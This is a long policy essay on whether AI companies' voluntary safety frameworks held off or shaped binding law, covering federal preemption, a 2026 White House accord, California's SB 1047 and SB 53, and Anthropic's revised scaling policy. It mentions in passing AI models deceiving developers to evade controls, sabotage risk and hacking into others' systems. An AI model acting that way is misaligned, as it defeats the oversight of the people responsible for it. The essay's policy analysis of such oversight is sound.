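The Biden administration used the voluntary commitments as a step toward binding rules, which lasted about 15 months. Its officials did not cite the commitments as a reason to wait, so "crowding out" regulation poorly describes what they did. Some members of Congress may have felt less urgency because of the companies' promises, but Congress's failure to legislate does not show this, since it fails to legislate on many subjects where no one has made such promises.

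### Attempts to override state law

With no federal statute, binding rules came from the states, including California's SB 53. The threat to these rules from federal preemption differs from crowding out because preemption removes laws that legislators wanted enough to pass. The two can overlap if someone offers voluntary action as a reason for states not to legislate. OpenAI did this in March 2025, when it proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies that would include relief from state laws. A company using voluntary action to argue against binding rules would count against Christiano's defence of RSPs, but OpenAI was offering cooperation with the government, not claiming that its own safety framework made state law unnecessary.

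Attempts to preempt state AI laws have mostly failed so far. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" to Congress. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out.

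A Utah bill shows more clearly what the administration objected to. HB 286 would have required large AI developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Much of this resembled what the leading companies already did voluntarily. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. A Republican legislator had tried to take the step Hubinger called "obvious", making common practice mandatory, but the Republican White House opposed it despite what companies were already doing.

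### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
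- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them as well;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The outside auditors are its most substantial part, and Anthropic's first RSP had promised nothing equivalent. But the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could both meet their commitments with auditors of very different rigour. None of the four promises is an if-then commitment. The companies did not name a capability that would require particular safeguards, or say when they would delay or pause.

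By 2026, the Trump administration openly preferred voluntary commitments to law. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also described the approach as self-policing, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

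The accord probably did not cause the refusal to regulate, because the administration had already been fighting state laws for more than a year. Earlier in September, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Lyon's argument about environmental taxes applies here because politics had ruled out stronger measures before the voluntary agreement appeared. The accord also had little to do with the advocates of 2023 and drew its authority from the president and the executives who signed it.

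The signatories of the four-point AI accord accepted that governments might sensibly make its promises compulsory later, according to wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Biden's White House had been much firmer, calling its own commitments a first step towards binding obligations.

If the accord was meant to reduce demand for regulation, it had not done so by December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Data centres are unpopular for reasons such as electricity prices, so the poll does not measure concern about safety alone. But House members from both parties also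 founded a caucus on AI safety and innovation in November and planned to help write bills.

The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, has also been getting stricter since Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

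The accord is best described as an attempted substitute for law. It has not yet displaced any legislation, but two months is a short time to judge it. Trump could veto whatever the new Congress passes and cite the accord as his reason, which would be much stronger evidence for the critics than anything in the American record so far.

### Companies that asked for law

Some companies with safety frameworks were also asking for binding rules. In June 2025, Amodei argued against the ten-year moratorium on state laws and proposed a federal requirement that frontier developers publish their policies for testing models and reducing risks. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters, less than three weeks before it signed the voluntary accord. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes a November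 essay in which Amodei set out principles for AI legislation, including risk assessments, auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. When Burnham announced his guardrails, Amodei said that the principle of human control "needs real mechanisms behind it", according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

This gives the defence some support. If safety frameworks mainly served to keep regulation away, the companies that had one would have little reason to ask for a law. Hubinger expects companies bound by a restriction to want their rivals bound as well. That looks reasonable in Anthropic's case, since Amodei's 2025 proposal would have required competitors to do something Anthropic already did.

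There are two reasons to read these requests with caution. First, several followed the incidents of summer 2026, and a company whose models have just broken into someone else's systems may ask for regulation because it expects to be regulated anyway. Second, a company may ask for national rules because they would be strict or because they would replace stricter state rules. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, says the industry's real aim is a single consistent standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such a standard could be stronger or weaker than SB 53.

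OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in 2025 and for mandatory national rules in 2026. These requests are consistent if the national rules override the state ones. They would conflict under Trahan's new version, which would leave stronger state laws in force. If the new Congress takes up that version in 2027, the companies will have to take a position on it, and that position will be better evidence of what they want than a general call for law.

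## How company policies entered SB 53 and other laws

The defenders' best evidence comes from California, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, spent two years trying to turn company safety policies into law. He unveiled his first attempt, SB 294, on 13 September 2023, six days before Anthropic published the first RSP and almost two weeks before METR posted its definition of one.

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* already used the vocabulary of RSPs, saying the bill would make AI labs "practice responsible scaling". Labs would have to tell the state which dangers they were testing for, how they planned to improve the tests, what they would do about warning signs, and when it would be dangerous to give a model unpredictable new abilities. A reviewing body would assess these plans and audit labs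 where needed. The proposal included all five of METR's components in some form. It also went beyond any RSP by making developers liable for damage from foreseeable risks.

The resemblance arose because Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center. The office also quoted the center's founder, Christiano, in support of the bill. He said that clear policies at labs for spotting dangerous capabilities early and responding to them would eliminate most of the risk and keep almost all of the benefit. California could hold labs accountable "without meaningfully slowing down innovation" by requiring such policies, he said.

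Before any company had published an RSP, Christiano, one of the idea's designers, publicly asked a legislature to make such policies compulsory. This counts against the charge that the endorsers offered governments a substitute for law, and it is better evidence than the disclaimers they wrote in October. It also partly supports Campos, who expected officials to enjoy hearing that they did not have to choose between capability and safety, since Christiano had told them roughly that.

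The dates complicate the claim that company policies were a first draft of law. In California, SB 294 and the first company policy developed at the same time, with help from some of the same people. SB 294 could not have become law that year because it was an intent bill, which lawmakers use to collect comments before they write a full text.

### What SB 1047 added to company practice

Wiener introduced the full text as SB 1047 in February 2024, and it passed both houses at the end of August. His office said in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", but that was true of only part of the bill.

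The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than $100 million and 10²⁶ operations to train, as well as to expensive modifications of such models. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

Before training began, the developer would have to write a "safety and security protocol". This was the part that resembled an RSP. The protocol had to set out protections, a testing procedure, conditions for shutting the model down, and a procedure for changing the protocol. It also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. In 2023, Wasil had wanted this kind of precision from RSPs.

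The bill then added duties that no company had accepted in its own policy. It barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It required them to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, to be able to shut a model down promptly and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, and could be sued for breaking the rules. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations updating the definition of a covered model. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

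The ban on release was the closest thing to a legal pause, but unlike an if-then commitment, it did not name a capability that would trigger it. A developer would first have to judge for itself whether a risk was unreasonable, and the Attorney General could later challenge that judgement in court. The ban also let the developer continue training, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy could require a pause in training as well. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill created no licensing regime, and called basic risk assessments, with a prohibition only in extreme cases, the bare minimum Californians should expect.

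SB 1047 provides an example that Karnofsky did not have when he made the floor argument. California's legislature took the companies' policies as a starting point and passed a stricter bill, but the governor vetoed it.

### Voluntary commitments as an argument for and against the bill

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that rules for frontier models belonged at the federal level, because chemical and biological weapons are matters of national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It also warned that companies and engineers might leave California. It listed the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained in July 2023 among the federal efforts already under way, and said they had given the industry a valuable framework for standardizing safety work. OpenAI described the commitments as part of President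 Biden's executive order, although companies had made them three months before he signed it.

OpenAI used voluntary commitments to argue against the bill, which is one of the things that would count against Christiano's defence. But in its letter it cited the White House's commitments and did not mention its own Preparedness Framework. The commitments were a minor part of its case, meant to show that Washington was dealing with the problem, and OpenAI supported several bills in Congress in the same letter.

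Other opponents objected to this kind of regulation in general. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the United States' global lead in technology. In its letter, OpenAI also cited several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, who had encouraged the governor to veto the bill.

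Wiener used the companies' own promises to argue for SB 1047. In his reply to OpenAI, quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he called it a highly reasonable bill that asked large labs "to do what they’ve already committed to doing", namely test their models for catastrophic risks. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. As Christiano had predicted, a company that has publicly promised something has trouble calling it impossible. This argument supports the testing requirement but doesn't justify the audits or the ban on release, which the companies had not promised.

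### The amendments Anthropic requested

Anthropic's letters are the most informative documents in the dispute because the company had been applying its own RSP for nearly a year. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support SB 1047 only if the legislature made a set of amendments. It described the bill's protocols as broadly similar in spirit to its RSP and the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had applied the RSP to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a model covered by the bill. It also said that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on its own.

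Both statements helped the case for a law, but in the rest of the letter Anthropic used the same experience to argue that the law should be less demanding. Its leaders had worked on the RSP for months, yet its first use had revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic called such policies "wet clay" and warned that a state that prescribed their content too early might lock the industry into bad practices. It therefore proposed requiring developers to publish a protocol, without the state prescribing or enforcing its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would act only if a company failed to publish or implement a protocol, if it lied about the protocol, or if catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened and a weakness in a company's protocol had materially contributed to it, the company would share liability.

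Anthropic was making the testbed argument to the legislature about its own testing, and used it to ask for freedom to continue. It also asked the legislature to drop the planned regulator, remove contractors from the whistleblower protections, delete the requirement that cloud companies check their customers, and extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days.

The legislature accepted many of the amendments, including the removal of the planned regulator, but gave some of that body's powers to an existing state agency. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. In the letter, which Amodei signed, Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

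In its August letter, Anthropic acknowledged that voluntary policies were weak. Some companies still had none, others had been vague, and nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its policy or test results. Even compulsory publication would not be enough, since companies could then "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. Anthropic also wanted firmer incentives, and suggested stronger liability, private regulators or rules for insurers. It thought more prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices were better established, in as little as two or three years (the two-year mark was August 2026).

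### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, more specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He wrote that such a law "could give the public a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. He wanted regulation based on empirical analysis of where the technology was going.

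Newsom's message does not mention the companies' RSPs or their commitments to the White House. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He cited guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and risk analyses by his own agencies as evidence that experts were already at work. Voluntary policies may still have reassured him, since a governor's published reasons may leave out some of his actual ones. Like critics of RSPs, Newsom worried about a false sense of security, but he worried that a law would create it.

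Senator Scott Wiener's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Newsom then convened a working group led by three academics and policy experts. One was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had published Karnofsky's paper on if-then commitments that same month. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will join the company. The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. It favoured transparency about companies' safety practices, incident reporting and stronger whistleblower protections, but did not endorse a particular bill.

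### What SB 53 requires

Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later rounds of training. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

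The law defines catastrophic risks as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic's first RSP did.

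SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from using its models internally. The company has to explain how it sets its thresholds, but the state doesn't tell it where to set them, so a company can comply with either a high or a low threshold.

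The company must review its framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The law requires a company to follow its current framework but allows it to write a weaker one. Anthropic had made a stricter promise in 2023, to publish changes before acting on them.

A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services non-public summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

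SB 53 requires all frontier developers, regardless of size, to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, although METR's 2023 example treated theft as a danger in itself. SB 1047 would have counted any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 does cover one kind of incident in which nobody has yet been hurt. A model's deception of its developer counts if the model uses it to get around controls, it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it materially increases catastrophic risk.

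Employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks may report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and the developer may not punish them. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on its investigation. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

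Only the Attorney General can sue for violations of the publishing and reporting rules. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including each failure to comply with its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one such penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

### Company practice as the law's stated source

Lawmakers acknowledged that the framework duty came from company practice. The act's opening findings state that the major developers have already established frontier AI frameworks "as an industry best practice". The findings also state that not every developer's reporting is consistent enough to protect the public, so the state needs to make reporting mandatory. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create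 a level playing field.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the Secure AI Project, one of three groups that sponsored the bill, and its allies called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023, also backed the bill. Anthropic was the first large AI company to back it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

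This is good evidence that voluntary policies helped the bill. Its sponsors could point to a requirement that the leading companies were already meeting, much as Hubinger had predicted. It is also evidence that these policies made it harder to argue for further requirements, because a sponsor who defends a bill by saying that companies already do nearly all of it has a poor argument for adding anything they don't do.

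Even that concession did little to reduce opposition. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, still argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that publishing detailed reports could expose trade secrets, and that companies would have to plan for speculative misuse. It preferred a threshold based on what models can do and how people use them rather than on computing power. None of its quoted arguments relied on voluntary policies being good enough.

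The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the provisions that the legislature removed to meet objections of this kind. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, fined companies up to $10 million, protected contractors who reported dangers, and let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. The committee called the result "a very light-touch approach".

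Much of the final law matches what Anthropic requested in July 2024. Companies decide what goes into the framework, the state mainly enforces requirements to publish it, follow it and be honest, and most incident reports are due within 15 days. But Anthropic had offered to accept more liability after a catastrophe in return for fewer controls before one, and SB 53 imposes no new liability for harm. The law has the transparency Anthropic described in its letter to Newsom but lacks most of the stronger incentives. The documents don't show that Anthropic caused this outcome, since the governor's working group had also recommended transparency and the governor had already vetoed the stricter bill.

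### Publishing a framework and stopping at a threshold

People who say that these laws codified RSPs can mean either that a company must now publish a framework and follow it, or that a company must stop when a model reaches a dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready. The table compares the two California texts with METR's five components and shows who decides how strict each requirement is.

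| RSP component | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | State: no unreasonable risk of critical harm | Company: describes the thresholds it uses |
| Protections | State: reasonable care, reasonable security and the ability to shut down | Company: describes its safeguards and security |
| Evaluation | Both: the company designs tests that must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company: describes its tests and publishes summaries of the results |
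| Response | State: no release while the risk is unreasonable. Company: decides when it would shut a model down | Company: no duty to pause unless its own framework contains one |
| Accountability | State: annual outside audits, incident reports and lawsuits by the Attorney General | State: publication, incident reports, whistleblower protection and fines, but no audits |

Under SB 53, the state sets the standard only in the last row. A promise to pause is enforceable only as long as the company keeps it in its framework.

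Other governments have adopted similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish their frameworks for catastrophic risk. Illinois's SB 315, of July 2026, adds the independent audits that California had removed. In the European Union, the safety chapter of the Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Wiener's office pointed out that the European rules have companies disclose their plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53's disclosures are less detailed but public.

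The European code comes closest to requiring a pause. Companies that sign it commit to going ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. But they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, and neither the code nor SB 53 specifies a capability at which every developer must stop.

This difference explains two assessments from early 2026 that seem to contradict each other. When Anthropic replaced its RSP with version 3.0 that February, it counted SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code among the policy's successes. Governments had begun to require published frameworks, which Anthropic said was exactly what the RSP had set out to encourage. A commenter in an online discussion of the new version wrote that the case for RSPs had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which was "now extremely unlikely to happen". The commenter was almost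 certainly Hubinger, since he was defending his own earlier post on the subject and his claim that the policy's conditions for pausing were clear.

Hubinger's 2023 account ended with governments requiring companies to stop until they could show that a model was not deceiving them. No such requirement has passed, so SB 53 is consistent with his pessimism. He also said that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy relied on transparency instead. Anthropic was right about the publishing requirement, but it judged itself generously. It had also hoped that reaching a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to require the same safeguards, and it listed that hope among the failures. Its tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it thought that safety had yet to gain meaningful support in the federal government.

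In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog, Williams and Freund agree that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, reasoning that one developer acting alone would only fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund argue that this reasoning should lead the company to push harder for binding rules on everyone, and that its efforts seem to fall short of that. They quote Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, as saying that sufficient regulation "isn’t looking likely".

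### Whether the laws replace self-regulation

A critic can accept this history and still say that the laws made self-regulation enforceable without replacing it. Under SB 53, companies still write their own rules, but the Attorney General can now penalize a company for breaking or misrepresenting them, which was impossible in 2023. This is a real improvement in accountability, the weakest of METR's components. It does little to address Campos's complaint that nobody outside the company had set an acceptable level of risk, and Ellen would probably see it as the capture he predicted.

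Enforcement can also give companies a reason to promise less. A company can now be fined for missing a demanding safeguard it committed to, but not for declining to make the commitment. Anthropic addresses its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The RSP's most ambitious goals are now public targets that Anthropic will grade itself on, an approach it says it borrowed partly from the transparency laws it had been advocating. Its other stated reasons for the change were chiefly competition and the difficulty of meeting its higher safety levels alone, so SB 53 may have had little to do with it. The incentive still works against the hope that company policies would grow stricter with experience.

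Defenders reply that a weak law creates powers that a later one can strengthen. California now has a legal definition of a frontier developer, an office that receives incident reports, protected whistleblowers and a prosecutor who can act on a broken promise. A future legislature could add a minimum threshold or a duty to pause without first having to create these. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the law's supporters described it as a first step. The best evidence for this view so far is Illinois's audit requirement, which came within ten months of SB 53. The revised FRONTIER Act in Congress would also require audits in some cases.

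Within California, though, officials have almost no power to raise the requirements themselves. From 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department can't make those changes itself, and its review doesn't cover what developers must do. Anthropic had said when endorsing the bill that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology advances, but the legislature removed the Attorney General's limited power to do so. Stricter requirements will need a new bill signed by the governor, and federal preemption could override the existing law before then.

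The changes in California's bills also went against what Karnofsky had hoped for. SB 294 proposed audits and strong liability, and SB 1047 added a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53, the bill that became law, has none of these, although companies had by then spent two years gaining experience with their policies. It still requires more than Anthropic's first RSP did on scope and reporting to the state, but less on pausing. A defender can answer that the governor's veto of SB 1047 showed that political will was weak, which is Karnofsky's second case. But even in that case he had hoped for a conditional pause, which California left to the companies.

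## Whether companies kept their policies and could be held to them

SB 53 lets California fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the company may rewrite the framework whenever it likes. Before the law, companies could break or rewrite their frameworks without legal consequence, so their conduct then is a good guide to how much their policies constrained them. If the policies did not bind companies, the advocates had lent their credibility to something weaker than officials might have supposed. Anthropic has the longest record. Its policy led it to build safeguards it probably would not have built otherwise, but the company dropped its promise to pause before that promise had ever forced it to.

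### What version 3.0 replaced

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force until February 2026, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had to pause development and deployment if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time.

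Anthropic's policy included an exception, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

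Anthropic never used this exception. Instead, it rewrote the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Campos had warned in 2023 that escape clauses would undo the commitments. He was right that the commitment to pause would not last, but Anthropic ended it by amending the policy.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry still match capabilities with safeguards. Anthropic's own plans go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. Early goals included unconventional research into information security, central records of all critical development work, and proposals for laws that would tighten as risks grew.

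Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must disclose in these reports where its safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a report with little or nothing redacted and publish their assessment. Anthropic can now go ahead with a high-risk model if it explains its decision, whereas previously it would have had to pause.

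Anthropic blamed ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the highest safety levels alone. On the last point, it cited the research organization RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Wasil had warned of such easy definitions in 2023, and Anthropic deserves some credit for not adopting them.

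By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the new policy four more times, up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some changes made the policy more accountable. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Other changes affected what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons that were revised after the previous report. Frequent revision of a threshold makes it harder for an outsider to say that a company has crossed one, even though a new threshold can be better than the old one.

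### Karnofsky's account of what the policies were for

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the new version the next month. On the day it came out, he published an essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), that is also his reassessment of what he had endorsed in 2023. He lists three goals that he had for RSPs from the start:

- to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because falling short of a published standard would embarrass them;
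- to test practices that could later feed into regulation;
- to build agreement about what the risks are and what might reduce them.

He writes that a voluntary pause was not a core goal. He thought a few companies far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat, but none of the three goals depended on it. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and says Anthropic is responsible for that.

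His main argument against a promise to pause is that a company may spend a long time in what he calls the "grey zone", where it can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high. METR's 2023 escape clause assumed that a company would at some point know its models were dangerous and could then raise the alarm. Anthropic entered the grey zone for biological weapons in May 2025. More than nine months later, after supporting a large randomized laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

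Karnofsky thinks that a company pausing in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm. He expects that its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity and governments would do nothing. This is a serious objection to one company pausing alone, but it depends on who carries the burden of proof. For Wasil and for Bengio and colleagues, a developer that cannot show its model is safe already has a reason to stop. Karnofsky accepts something close to this for the industry as a whole. He compares Anthropic's recommendations to US regulation of medicines, since each developer would have to make a case that its risks are low. Anthropic will not, however, accept that burden on its own.

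He also argues that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down, possibly for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were less capable, or safeguards further along, than they were. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. But two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

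Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the consequence so that the company could be honest about the risk. The same evidence also supports keeping the consequence and having someone outside the company judge the risk, which critics of self-regulation had been asking for since 2023. Karnofsky would presumably answer that no public body was ready to do this, and that a private reviewer with the power to stop Anthropic would have no power over its competitors.

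Regulation has fallen short of his hopes. He writes that the most promising laws mostly require companies to have something like an RSP, and that nothing close to passing requires ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about which measures companies can take without slowing down. He now puts less weight on getting companies to agree that a strict regime would be desirable, and more on getting them to adopt useful practices that lawmakers can then require. This narrows the floor argument. Voluntary practice can still set a minimum for the law, but mainly where it does little to slow companies down.

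He also considered that regulators might conclude from the change that companies' talk of safety meant little, or that companies cannot keep the risks low without regulation. He thought both conclusions were mostly true and saw no value in hiding either. An official who had relied on the 2023 policy would not have learned this until more than two years later.

### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

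The record largely supports Karnofsky's account of his position. METR's 2023 post contained an escape clause, and in his 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper Karnofsky suggested that a company might stop following its commitments if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Oliver Habryka, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent. One commenter disagreed, pointing to the promises to delay in Karnofsky's earlier writing on if-then commitments. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the benefits to come through policy.

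But Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic in 2023, and people who did described the policy differently. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. Some told him Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He told them that protecting them from such hackers was an absurd goal, and he remembers employees replying that he lacked the expertise to judge.

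Much of this is Habryka's recollection of private conversations, but Hubinger's 2023 reply to a critic is public. Hubinger said that the conditions for pausing were very clear, quoted the sentence in which Anthropic committed to pausing, and said it was hard to take the critic seriously. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger maintained that he had only been explaining what it said, not promising that it would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that assures users it will never share their private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

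Hubinger is right on the literal question, since version 1.0 stated conditions for a pause and said that the board could amend them. But few people who hear that a company "commits to pause" will think this means it will pause unless it changes its mind. The text allowed revisions, but Hubinger's defense of it gave critics little reason to expect any.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version of the RSP, says in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism, and he includes himself in that criticism. He also says that no version of the RSP made clear what a "commitment" was, or what would follow if Anthropic broke one.

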